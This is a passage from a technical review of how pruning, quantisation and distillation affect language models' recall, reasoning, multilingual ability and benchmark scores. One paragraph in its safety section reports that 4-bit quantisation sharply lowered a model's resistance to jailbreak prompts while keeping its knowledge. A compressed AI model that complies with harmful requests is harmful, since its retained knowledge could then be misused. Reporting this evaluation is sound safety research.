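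The 2:4 pattern in the last two rows also deletes half the weights, but it requires two zeros in every group of four neighbouring weights. Some Nvidia chips can use this regularity to run the pruned layers about 1.6 times as fast. The restriction causes the extra damage. Suppose four neighbouring weights have scores of 9, 8, 7 and 1, and the next four have 2, 1, 1 and 1. Pruning without the restriction keeps the 9, 8, 7 and 2, but the 2:4 pattern deletes the 7 and keeps a 1 instead. Important weights evidently cluster enough for this to matter, so the harm depends on which weights are deleted as well as how many.

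Beyond 50% sparsity, the results depend on both the model and the pruning algorithm, so any reported limit partly reflects the method used. At 70% sparsity, Wanda raises the perplexity of LLaMA-7B to 84.50. Adding a SparseGPT-style correction step lowers it to 29.65, which is still far from usable. OPT-175B reached 60% sparsity with almost no increase in perplexity. In *ALPS* (2024), a better optimiser reduced the output error of one OPT-13B layer at 80% sparsity to 7.6%, compared with 12% for SparseGPT and more than 20% for other methods.

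Pruning also harms larger models less. At 50% sparsity, SparseGPT raised the perplexity of the smallest OPT model, with 125 million weights, from 27.66 to 36.85. For OPT-175B, perplexity fell from 8.35 to 8.21, a slight improvement. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that large models have more weights than they need. Retraining can reduce the damage to smaller models. After removing half of LLaMA-7B's weights, Sun and colleagues retrained it for up to three days on four GPUs, keeping the deleted weights at zero. Its perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98, close to the original 5.68.

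### Deleting neurons and layers

Deleting a whole neuron means deleting all the weights that lead into and out of it, which leaves less freedom to keep the useful ones. *LoRAShear* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) first works out which weights have to be removed together. It then prunes each group on its own, measures how much the model's output changes, and protects the groups that cause the most change. It gradually shrinks the least important of the remaining groups to zero while small added adapters learn to compensate, and finishes with further training. Removing 20% of LLaMA this way reduced its performance by about 1%, and after a 50% cut it kept 82%. Chen and colleagues infer that knowledge is unevenly distributed, since pruning some groups makes the model collapse. However, they measured how much the output depends on a group, which is not necessarily how much knowledge the group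 contains.

Layers are the largest pieces that researchers commonly remove. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of consecutive layers that hardly change the residual stream. They compared the stream entering a block, x, with the stream leaving it, y, at the last token of a text:

d = (1/π) × arccos(x · y / (|x| |y|))

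The distance d is 0 if the vectors entering and leaving the block point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. For example, if the incoming stream has length 10 and the block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the angle between the incoming and outgoing streams is 5.7 degrees and d is about 0.03. After choosing how many layers to remove, the researchers found the block of that length with the smallest average distance, deleted it, and connected the layer before the gap to the layer after it. They then "healed" the model by briefly training a small adapter on web text. The blocks with the smallest distances were usually deep in the network, but the very last layer changed the stream a lot and had to stay.

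As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which guessing scores 25%, stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. A cruder rule, which deletes the deepest layers except the last, worked almost as well after healing (brief fine-tuning after the cut) but failed quickly without healing. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and does not teach the model new facts.

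Pruning any amount of Llama 2 70B lowered its scores on two other tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text), and steadily raised its loss on web text. MMLU scores stayed flat even when the model had to reason in writing before answering, so the need to write a long answer doesn't explain the difference. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers probably store much of the knowledge and deeper ones do more complicated computation.

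The flat curve is weaker evidence for the claim about storage than it looks. A multiple-choice score doesn't change as long as the correct option stays ahead of the other three, so the model's confidence in that option could fall from 90% to 40% without lowering the score. The deep layers may also have held backup routes to facts, like those that Hochman and colleagues found, and removing a backup has no visible effect while the main route works. The exam questions used to produce the curves also don't separate recalling a fact from working something out.

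Two studies give more direct evidence that deep layers contribute little. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped one layer at a time and measured how the later ones responded. In the second half of the network, skipping a layer hardly changed what later layers computed. The study also mapped the layers of a shallow model onto those of a deeper one trained separately. The layers matched up in order, as though the deeper model had spread the same computation over more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, regardless of how they were trained or how hard the task was, though it describes some of its measures as unstable. *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises one proposed explanation, that the way most current models rescale each layer's input lets the residual stream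 keep growing with depth. A late layer's addition would then be small by comparison and hardly change the stream.

Frantar and Alistarh's results seem to show the opposite. When they applied the 2:4 pattern to two-thirds of the layers in OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, leaving the last third intact gave the best accuracy, so later layers were more sensitive. Differences in the models and measures may fully explain the conflict. Another possible explanation is that a thinned layer does more harm than a missing one, because it still adds output containing errors to the residual stream.

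### Lost arithmetic and unmatched brackets

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted 25% of the layers from instruction-following models of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, then trained each pruned model on answers written by the original. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tests where it had to write a summary, a program or a worked solution.

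More favourable training did not close the gap. Three pruned models had all their weights retrained on the original models' solutions to GSM8K training problems, and were then tested on new problems of the same kind. Llama's accuracy rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, but it had been 79.3% before pruning. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, and Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

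To find the cause, the researchers removed single layers and examined the mistakes that resulted. One pruned model set up a word problem about chickens correctly but calculated 32 × 6 as 364. Another wrote a short program that opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one. Such errors might come from a general inability to write coherently, so the researchers devised a test that requires only a one-token answer, with questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?". Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama sharply lowered accuracy even on this test. Removing layer 23 from Qwen sharply increased bracket errors. In several of these cases the writing was otherwise fluent, and summaries of news articles hardly suffered.

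Arithmetic and bracket matching therefore depend on particular layers, and losing just one of them can break the skill. The sensitive layers differ between models and are not always the deepest, which fits poorly with the simple view that shallow layers hold knowledge and deep layers do the reasoning. However, a layer in a model of this size contains hundreds of millions of weights, so the result locates arithmetic only very roughly.

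It is unclear whether more training could restore these skills. Shrestha and colleagues tested a public Nvidia model made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and distilling the original into the remaining layers, using about 94 billion tokens. The original scored 58% on their arithmetic test, while the pruned model scored 13%. Distillation followed by their own fine-tuning did not restore its arithmetic. They consider this result only suggestive because the model's developers reported better results after further training on mathematics and code.

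### Single weights that ruin a model

A model may be able to spare a whole layer but not one particular weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight out of nearly 7 billion in LLaMA-7B to zero. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Deleting 7,000 other unusually large weights instead, some of them larger than this one, left accuracy at 69.2%. They found between one and six such "super weights" in each model they list, all in MLP blocks and most in early layers.

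In LLaMA-7B, the super weight multiplies an input that is already large and produces an enormous value in one position of the residual stream. Layers only add to the stream, so the value persists through the rest of the network, at the same size and in the same place whatever the prompt. One effect is to lower the probability of very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the value but not the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

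A super weight cannot contain the knowledge that disappears with it, because a 16-bit weight holds at most 16 bits, about a third of the information in one invented biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The facts must still be in the other weights, which no longer work together without the constant they depend on. Deleting a super weight also damages everything at once, unlike removing a stored fact. Suppressing Yona and colleagues' Obama neuron left facts about Trump almost untouched.

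Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and perplexity exploded in all five. In five other models, they deleted the two largest weights and saw no effect, which they suggest means the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose those weights by size alone, while Yu and colleagues look for the spike that a super weight produces, so the five unharmed models may have super weights that Subramanian and colleagues missed. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar concentration in mixture-of-experts models, where a very small number of experts play a pivotal role.

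The same study found that training only very large weights is also a bad way to add new knowledge. Training only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on a set of science questions reduced its accuracy from 60.7% to 26.3%, roughly what guessing would score. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64.2%.

### Four bits per weight

In round-to-nearest, the simple rounding scheme described earlier, the gap between levels depends on the range of each group of weights:

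step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (number of levels − 1)

With 16 levels and weights running from −0.7 to 0.8, the step is 0.1 and the rounding error is at most 0.05. Adding a single weight of 8.0 to the group increases the step to 0.58, and almost all the other weights then round to only three levels. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues set the super weight aside, clip the other outliers to a smaller range, round everything, and put the super weight back at full precision.

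GPTQ, a more elaborate method, rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns it hasn't yet rounded, as SparseGPT does after a deletion. Frantar and Alistarh combined the two methods on OPT-175B, deleting half the weights and rounding the rest to 4 bits. This takes an average of 3 bits per original weight, because half the weights take 4 bits each and marking which ones remain takes 1 bit per position. The compressed model's perplexity was 8.29, against 8.35 for the original and 8.68 for a version that kept every weight at 3 bits. The original evidently had more weights and more precision than it needed to reach this perplexity.

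Allen-Zhu and Li's small models did much worse at 4 bits, when they were packed with as many facts as they could hold. The contrast suggests that the damage depends on how much training has put into the weights, and Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tested this on ordinary text. They trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens each, quantised them with GPTQ, and fitted a formula to the increase in loss:

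extra loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits per weight after quantisation, while C, a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. The fitted values of a and b are similar, so the damage depends roughly on D/N, the number of training tokens per weight. The damage also grows exponentially as P decreases. For some of the models with the most training tokens per weight, more training data improved the original model but made its quantised version worse.

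Kumar and colleagues tentatively suggest that more training compresses more information into each weight, leaving less redundancy, so the same rounding error destroys more. This would also explain why large models are resilient. If all the models in a family train on the same text, the largest has the fewest tokens per weight, and they did find that larger models degraded less when the amount of data was fixed.

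Fullness may not be the only reason quantisation does more damage to models trained for longer. *Scaling laws for post-training quantized large language models* found that quality after quantisation is hard to predict, and linked it to how steeply the loss rises when the trained weights change slightly. Longer training could make that rise steeper without adding many facts. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's result is consistent with this, since changing only the learning-rate schedule altered how much their low-precision models could hold. Greater damage from quantisation is therefore a sign of less slack in the weights, but it doesn't measure how much they store.

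Current models are trained for much longer than those in most pruning studies. Kumar and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, 100 times the ratio of roughly 20 that makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. They trained their own models on up to about 1,000 tokens per weight and checked the formula only on models of up to 1.7 billion weights. Gromov and colleagues suggest that heavily trained models may have fewer redundant weights, but they did not test this. If so, a heavily trained model would tolerate less than the 50–60% sparsity that OPT-175B tolerated in 2023.

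### Rare knowledge and average scores

All these methods are designed to preserve average performance, usually on general web text, and none targets a particular ability. If a pruned model can no longer answer questions about chemistry, the deleted weights may have held its knowledge of chemistry, or they may have supported something more basic, as the layers needed for arithmetic supported mathematical word problems. If it can still answer them, the remaining weights are enough for chemistry, but they may be enough for everything else as well.

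Averaging also makes rare knowledge more likely to be deleted. SparseGPT and Wanda use a sample of 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens in total. Suppose one input to a layer has a value of 0.5 at every token, and another has a value of 10 when the text mentions a certain toxin, at one token in 10,000, and zero elsewhere. In Wanda's formula, the common input has size 256 and the rare one about 51. If their weights had equal magnitude, the weight for the toxin would score about five times lower and Wanda would delete it first, although its input is 20 times stronger when the toxin is mentioned. If the sample never mentions the toxin, that weight's score is zero.

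Losing rare facts would barely raise a model's perplexity. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on such facts, and pruning makes the model 100 times less likely to predict each of those tokens correctly. The average loss would rise by ln(100)/1,000, or about 0.005, which would raise LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 5.68 to 5.71. That increase is smaller than the difference in perplexity between Wanda and SparseGPT at 50% sparsity.

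## Benchmark comparisons: which abilities fail first

Perplexity can hide the loss of an entire ability, so researchers also test pruned models on separate abilities. Their results conflict. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) found that pruned models forget facts well before they lose the ability to use information in the prompt. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found that pruned models keep most of their knowledge but lose much of their reasoning ability. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, 2025) found that pruning small Llama models reduced their knowledge but improved their instruction-following. The three studies used different models and pruning methods, but much of the conflict comes from how they tested and scored the models.

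### Three orders of failure

Most tests mix fact recall with in-context learning. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues pruned four OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion weights, using SparseGPT for their main results, and gave them tests that depend less and less on stored facts. In a closed-book test, the prompt contains a question and one example of the answer format, so the model has to recall the answer. In an open-book test, the prompt also contains a passage that states the answer. A model could still answer from memory, so in another test the passage gives a false answer, and only that answer counts as correct.

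The remaining tests involve no facts about the world. The prompt lists 32 examples, each with four whole numbers between −10 and 10 and a label. A hidden rule determines the labels, and the model has to label a new set of numbers. The table shows how far Jin and colleagues could prune before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Test | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity within the 5% limit |
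|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed book | Weights | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed book | Weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA, open book | Passage or weights | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions, open book | Passage or weights | 60% |
| DisentQA, made-up answers | Passage only | 70% |
| Labels from a linear rule | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Labels from a small neural network | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Labels from a decision tree | Examples in the prompt | 70% |

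Smaller models trained from scratch also lost closed-book accuracy before open-book accuracy. Replacing the 30-billion-weight OPT model with the 13-billion-weight one reduced closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, but on open-book questions even the 6.7-billion-weight model stayed within 5% of the largest model's accuracy.

Von Rad and colleagues compared seven compression methods on instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each test, they divided the compressed model's score by the original's, then averaged these ratios. Their knowledge score covers five multiple-choice tests: MMLU, two sets of school science questions, HellaSwag, and PIQA, which tests physical common sense. Their reasoning score covers GSM8K, the harder mathematics problems in MATH-500, and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. After Wanda removed half of each model's weights, LLaMA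 kept 83.66% of its knowledge score but only 40.15% of its reasoning score, while Qwen kept 90.36% and 79.23%.

Martra deleted whole neurons from the MLP blocks of Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights, choosing those with the smallest gap between their largest and smallest incoming weights. Deleting 10% of the MLP neurons in the larger model lowered its MMLU score from 56.1% to 43.3% and its GSM8K score from 26.8% to 14.2%. Its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, rose from 9.4% to 13.1%.

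This gain probably doesn't reflect a general effect of pruning. Martra used base models, which had no training in following instructions and passed only about 10% of the test before pruning. Three other rules for choosing what to remove severely damaged the smaller model at 10% pruning, so the pattern is specific to one rule. A damaged model might also satisfy some instructions by accident, for example by stopping early and staying within a word limit. In *From LLMs to LRMs* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1% on IFEval. Its score fell to 68.2% or lower with all nine methods of removing or skipping 20% of the network, even after retraining.

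### Choosing an answer and writing one

Jin and colleagues had models write their answers, whereas the knowledge tests in *UNICOMP* are multiple-choice. An evaluator calculates the probability that the model gives each option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruning erases an answer or only makes the model less likely to write it. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages from the TyDiQA dataset. The model answered each question in two formats. It wrote an answer by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and it also chose among four options.

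Among questions that the unpruned model had answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model often failed to write the answer but still chose it from the list. This happened for 12% of the questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The pruned model got few questions wrong in both formats. Making the wrong options look more like the right one lowered the overall rate only slightly, from 27.2% to 26.5%.

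In these cases the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among the 151,936 tokens in the model's vocabulary, but greedy decoding picks only the top-ranked token. Random sampling can pick lower-ranked tokens, so Wen and colleagues also drew ten answers per question and checked whether any of them was right. Pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a right answer among the ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Sampling recovered 30.2% of the questions that the pruned model got wrong by greedy decoding, compared with about 20% for the unpruned model, so the answers lost through pruning were unusually easy to recover by sampling.

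Adding one worked example to the prompt also narrowed the gap between the original and pruned models, from 23.5 percentage points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may have helped partly by showing what kind of answer was wanted.

Pruning does seem to have removed some answers. Drawing ten samples recovered 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. In the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning damaged the ability to choose an answer at least as much as the ability to write one, and only the versions with 8 and 14 billion weights kept their multiple-choice scores nearly intact. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models store answers more redundantly. Size can't fully explain the results, because Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, showed a large gap between choosing and writing.

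The experiment is weaker evidence about stored knowledge than its framing suggests, because every prompt included a passage containing the answer. The right token may have ranked near the top because it was in the passage. The wrong options came from other questions, so the model could also have picked the right one by matching the options against the passage. The scoring was also strict. In one of the paper's examples, the original model gave "Around 1427" as the date the Azores were discovered, and the pruned model's answer, "the 15th century", counted as a failure although it was only less precise.

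Kurz, Chen and colleagues measured recall directly in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*. They removed half the weights of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, and tested it without supporting passages. With Wanda, its score for writing short factual answers in English fell from 32.1 to 17.0, a loss of 47%. Its score on the English version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 55.2% to 48.3%, a loss of 12.5%. The two tests cover different material, so the format may not account for the whole difference. But a model can evidently lose about half of its ability to state facts unaided while keeping most of its multiple-choice score, which removes much of the conflict between Jin and colleagues' results and the knowledge scores in *UNICOMP*.

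### Marks earned by guessing

Multiple-choice scores also include marks for lucky guesses. The ratios in *UNICOMP* leave these marks in, with the odd result that a model guessing every answer would appear to keep 43% of LLaMA's knowledge. A standard correction subtracts the score expected from guessing:

corrected retention = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

LLaMA's MMLU score fell from 61.38% to 40.59% under Wanda, a retention of 66%. Chance is 25%, and subtracting it from both scores gives a corrected retention of 15.59/36.38, or 43%. The table applies the same correction to the other tests, with chance at 50% for PIQA, which has two options, and at zero for GSM8K and MATH-500, where the model writes its own answer. The corrected figures are calculated here from the published scores, and von Rad and colleagues do not report them.

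| Retained after 50% pruning with Wanda | LLaMA, raw | LLaMA, corrected | Qwen, raw | Qwen, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66% | 43% | 93% | 90% |
| Average of the five knowledge tests | 84% | 72% | 90% | 84% |
| GSM8K | 25% | 25% | 87% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | 25% | 25% | 56% | 56% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70% | 0% (at chance) | 94% | 74% |

In LLaMA, the correction more than halves the gap between MMLU and GSM8K. The average of the knowledge tests falls less because the common-sense tests fall less. MMLU, which depends most on specialised facts, falls the most among them. In Qwen, MMLU and GSM8K decline almost equally, and only scores on the harder mathematics problems fall sharply. The two models differ much more on MMLU than knowledge and reasoning differ within Qwen.

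The correction also lowers the reasoning score, because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test. The pruned LLaMA scores 23.3% on it, no better than guessing, yet this counts as 70% retention in the published average because the unpruned LLaMA scored only 33.3%. With 198 questions, the unpruned score is too close to chance to measure a loss, so the GPQA figures for both models are best ignored. The mathematics scores alone show that LLaMA lost more reasoning than multiple-choice knowledge.

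Heavier damage makes the raw figures more misleading. With Wanda's 2:4 pattern, LLaMA scored 27.57% on MMLU, close to guessing, while its published knowledge retention was still 61%. Correcting for guessing has a similar effect on Martra's results. After losing 10% of its neurons, the 3-billion-weight model kept 77% of its MMLU score before the correction and 59% after it, which is close to the 53% it kept on GSM8K.

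The same caution applies to Jin and colleagues' labelling tests. Two of them have only two labels, so guessing would score 50%. A fall from 80% to 76% would be within their 5% limit, but it would remove 13% of what the model achieved beyond guessing. Their result with made-up answers is more reliable, because the model had to write a specific answer that appeared only in the passage. Accuracy on that test held at sparsities up to 70%.

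Pruning can raise a model's score on some benchmarks even as it damages the model. One version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, measures the total probability a model gives to the true options. As Martra pruned the 1-billion-weight model, this score rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but its accuracy at picking the single correct answer hardly changed, from 23.4% to 23.8%. Martra attributes most of the apparent gain to the scoring method. Pruning made the model less confident, which spread its probability more evenly over true and false options.

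### Small errors in long answers

A multiple-choice question needs one decision, whereas a mathematics solution can fail at any of many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. A drop in per-step reliability from 99% to 95% would therefore lower accuracy on 20-step problems from 82% to 36%, but it would lower accuracy on one-step questions by only 4 points.

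LLaMA's collapse on GSM8K could therefore come from modest damage. If every solution took 20 steps, a fall from 76.8% to 19.5% would mean that accuracy on each step had fallen from about 99% to about 92%.

Quantisation results give this explanation some support. With GPTQ at 4 bits, LLaMA's MMLU score changed by no more than 0.02 points, so guessing cannot have hidden much damage. The model kept 93% of its GSM8K score and 66% of its score on MATH-500, where solutions tend to be longer. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small rounding errors build up over long chains of reasoning. However, the MATH-500 problems are also harder, and Qwen kept 96% of its score on them at the same precision.

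Accumulated error doesn't explain every loss. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing certain layers damaged arithmetic even when the answer was a single token, so layer removal also damages some of the skills needed at each step. Answer length is also a poor predictor of which abilities fail. When Ding and colleagues used one layer-removal method to cut their instruction-following model by 20%, it kept 96% of its success at writing short programs but only 52% of its success on PopQA, which asks for short factual answers from memory. However, the programming test allowed ten attempts per problem, which would hide occasional errors.

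Ding and colleagues also trained a second version of Llama 3.1 8B to write out long reasoning before it answers. They pruned each version by 20% and retrained it on the kind of data used to train that version. Removing layers lowered the instruction-following model's multiple-choice scores by an average of 10%, while the reasoning model lost 44% of its average score on mathematics, science and programming. The reasoning model's score on a set of competition problems fell from 20% to 3.3% or zero, depending on the method.

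One method in the same study, SkipGPT, selects which parts of the network to skip for each token. At 20%, it preserved 97% of the instruction-following model's multiple-choice performance, but the reasoning model's score on MATH-500 dropped from 71.8% to zero, and its text became repetitive and incoherent. Ding and colleagues suspect that changing the route from token to token makes training unstable. The result shows that a multiple-choice average can give no sign of a loss of sustained reasoning, but it doesn't show that reasoning is stored in particular weights.

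Longer reasoning isn't always more fragile, though. In *UNICOMP*, an 8-billion-weight LLaMA model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length kept 65% of its GSM8K score at 50% sparsity, compared with 25% for the ordinary LLaMA-3.1-8B. Writing more may give a model chances to correct its mistakes, which the simple formula assumes it can't do. Size also matters among the Qwen3 reasoning models. Under Wanda, the 0.6-billion-weight model fell from 41.3% to 4.8%, while the 14-billion-weight model fell from 89.3% to 79.0%. The pruning algorithm can matter even more. The 32-billion-weight model scored 72.6% after Wanda and 0.8% after SparseGPT.

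Some of the reasoning loss comes from the web text that guides pruning, which contains few worked solutions. When von Rad and colleagues gave SparseGPT practice questions in mathematics and science instead, pruned LLaMA's score rose from 36.9% to 55.0% on GSM8K and from 48.3% to 56.9% on MMLU. Some of the practice questions came from GSM8K's training set, which gives the model an advantage on that test. Even so, the weights needed for reasoning were apparently no harder to keep than others, and the usual procedure had underestimated their importance.

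Von Rad and colleagues also tested whether the damage depended on which part of LLaMA they pruned. Reasoning collapsed wherever they pruned, even though they removed only 9.6% of the weights. But their main results show much less damage at 50% sparsity, and without an explanation for this contradiction, the test is weak evidence about whether location matters.

### Less-used languages and unusual examples

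Von Rad and colleagues tested pruned models on translated MMLU questions and found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training data, although pruning usually relies on English text. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, LLaMA kept 75% of its average score in ten well-resourced languages and 67% in five less-resourced ones (Bengali, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba). With the 2:4 pattern, it appeared to keep more of its score in the less-resourced languages (59%) than in the well-resourced ones (54%).

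These figures also need correcting for guessing, which accounts for more of the score in languages where the model was already weak. After this correction, which I calculated from the published scores, LLaMA pruned with Wanda retains 57% of its score in the well-resourced languages and 30% in the others. With the 2:4 pattern, it retains 21% and 14%, so the less-resourced languages' apparent advantage disappears. They lose a larger share in all eight combinations of model, algorithm and sparsity pattern. Quantisation shows no such consistent difference.

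Kurz and colleagues pruned Llama 3 8B to 50% sparsity with Wanda, using sample text in the same language as the test. On closed-book questions, the model kept 53% of its score in English, 46% in Spanish, 34% in Russian, 22% in German and only 5% in Arabic. Aya 23 8B, which had more multilingual training, kept 53% in English and between 41% and 62% in the other four languages. How unevenly pruning affects languages therefore depends partly on the model's training, and Llama's large loss in German shows that severe damage isn't limited to rare languages.

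Sample text in the language being tested protects fluency better than knowledge. When Kurz and colleagues pruned Llama with SparseGPT, its perplexity on Arabic rose from 13.7 to 39.8 with English sample text, but only to 19.1 with Arabic text. Using Arabic text also raised the closed-book score in Arabic from 0.4 to 3.9, still below the 9.1 it had before pruning. They think pruning preserves the dominant features of a language and neglects subtler ones, which several languages may share and which the model needs for knowledge and reasoning. Balanced multilingual text helped Wen and colleagues' pruned model both write answers and choose them, but the gap between its scores on the two tasks stayed at about 44 points.

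Pruned models also do badly on unusual examples, for similar reasons. Hooker and colleagues (2019 and 2020), as summarised by Jin and colleagues, found that pruning could harm under-represented categories more than others. Liebenwein and colleagues (2021) found larger losses on examples unlike the training data. Much of this work used image models, so it only indirectly supports the prediction that pruning a language model removes rare facts first. *UNICOMP* includes three tests with unfamiliar kinds of input, such as medical cases and requests that call for outside tools. LLaMA's average on these tests fell from 77.0% to 59.1% after pruning with Wanda, while Qwen's fell only from 69.0% to 65.5%.

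### Safety, fairness and privacy

Von Rad and colleagues used 30 datasets covering six aspects of reliability to test whether, as engineers often assume, a compressed model that keeps its general abilities also keeps the rest of its behaviour. Across 17 compressed models, those that kept more of their general performance also tended to keep more of their truthfulness, robustness and ethical judgement, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. The correlations were much weaker for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33), and close to zero for safety (−0.04).

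LLaMA quantised with GPTQ kept 99.9% of its knowledge score, but its score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, fell from 87.0% to 37.0%. Its overall safety score fell only to 84% of the original because it also averages in two other tests, on which the model slightly improved. Such a model would keep any dangerous knowledge it had while refusing fewer requests to use it. AWQ, another 4-bit method, reduced the jailbreak score only to 77.9%, and pruning with Wanda at 50% sparsity slightly raised it.

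The exact size of these changes is uncertain. Von Rad and colleagues used an automatic classifier to label many of the answers, and its labels matched human labels on only 8 of the 13 jailbreak examples they checked. It sometimes labeled a refusal written in unusual characters as harmful, and sometimes missed harmful answers in an odd format. Several compressed models also have jailbreak scores identical to two decimal places, which is hard to explain. And with only 17 models, the true correlations for fairness and privacy could be moderate even though the measured ones are weak.

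A compressed model that scores well on knowledge tests may no longer refuse harmful requests. A badly damaged model may also score well on safety only because it can't write a harmful answer. With the 2:4 sparsity pattern, LLaMA scored close to chance on MMLU but 91.0% for resisting jailbreaks.

### Which orders hold up

The best supported of these orders is Jin and colleagues' finding that models lose stored facts before they lose the ability to use facts in the prompt. Models had to write their answers in both the closed-book and open-book tests, and the scoring was the same, so neither format nor guessing can explain the difference. The order held in three model families, and for smaller models trained from scratch as well as pruned ones. It may be weaker outside English. When given a passage to read, Wen and colleagues' pruned Qwen3-8B lost 1.1 points in English but 21.3 in Swahili.

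Pruned models also tend to lose the ability to write a correct answer before the ability to choose one, though some small models are exceptions. This happened with Wanda and SparseGPT, and Ding and colleagues saw a similar pattern with methods that remove or shrink layers. We therefore can't safely conclude from multiple-choice scores that a model has kept its knowledge, or from a wrong written answer that it has lost it.

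Whether facts or reasoning fail first depends on the test and the amount of pruning. Ding and colleagues tested both abilities with questions that required written answers. With all six methods that permanently removed 20% of the network, the instruction-following model kept a smaller share of its PopQA score, which measures factual recall, than the reasoning model kept of its score on MATH-500, a mathematics test. One method left 37% of the PopQA score and 84% of the MATH-500 score. At 40%, the order reversed for five of the six methods, which left between 32% and 46% of the PopQA score and at most 6% of the MATH-500 score. The comparison is imperfect because the scores come from two different models, and retraining on worked solutions would help mathematics more than factual recall.

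Jin and colleagues propose a reason why fact recall fails before learning from the prompt. A model needs more weights to store more independent facts. Learning from the prompt may rely on one general procedure that the model reuses for every task, and a small set of weights could hold it. The claim about facts fits the capacity experiments with invented biographies, where larger models could store more. But as in the eight-neuron example, the ability's survival under heavy pruning doesn't show that the procedure sits in one place.

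They tested whether fact recall and in-context learning depend on different parts of LLaMA-13B by pruning only its attention layers or only its MLP blocks. Removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced closed-book accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The MLP blocks contain about twice as many weights, so pruning them by the same percentage removes about twice as many, which alone could cause more damage. In the labelling test, however, pruning the attention layers did about as much harm as pruning the MLP blocks. Fact recall therefore seems to depend on the MLP blocks more than in-context learning does, although Allen-Zhu and Li's models without MLP blocks could also store facts.

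## Distillation experiments: what a student model inherits

The order in which a pruned model loses abilities may partly reflect the criterion used to select which weights to delete. Distillation provides a separate check because the student learns its own weights in training. If facts need more capacity than skills, small students should fall short on facts first.

### The distillation loss

As well as matching the teacher's probabilities, a student often learns from the token that actually came next. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, give the standard loss, which at one position is

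loss = (1 − α) × (−ln q(correct token)) + α × τ² × Σ p_τ × ln(p_τ / q_τ)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier, with p for the teacher and q for the student. The constant α sets how closely the student follows the teacher rather than the text. The temperature τ flattens both sets of probabilities by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The factor τ² makes up for the weaker training signal from flatter probabilities.

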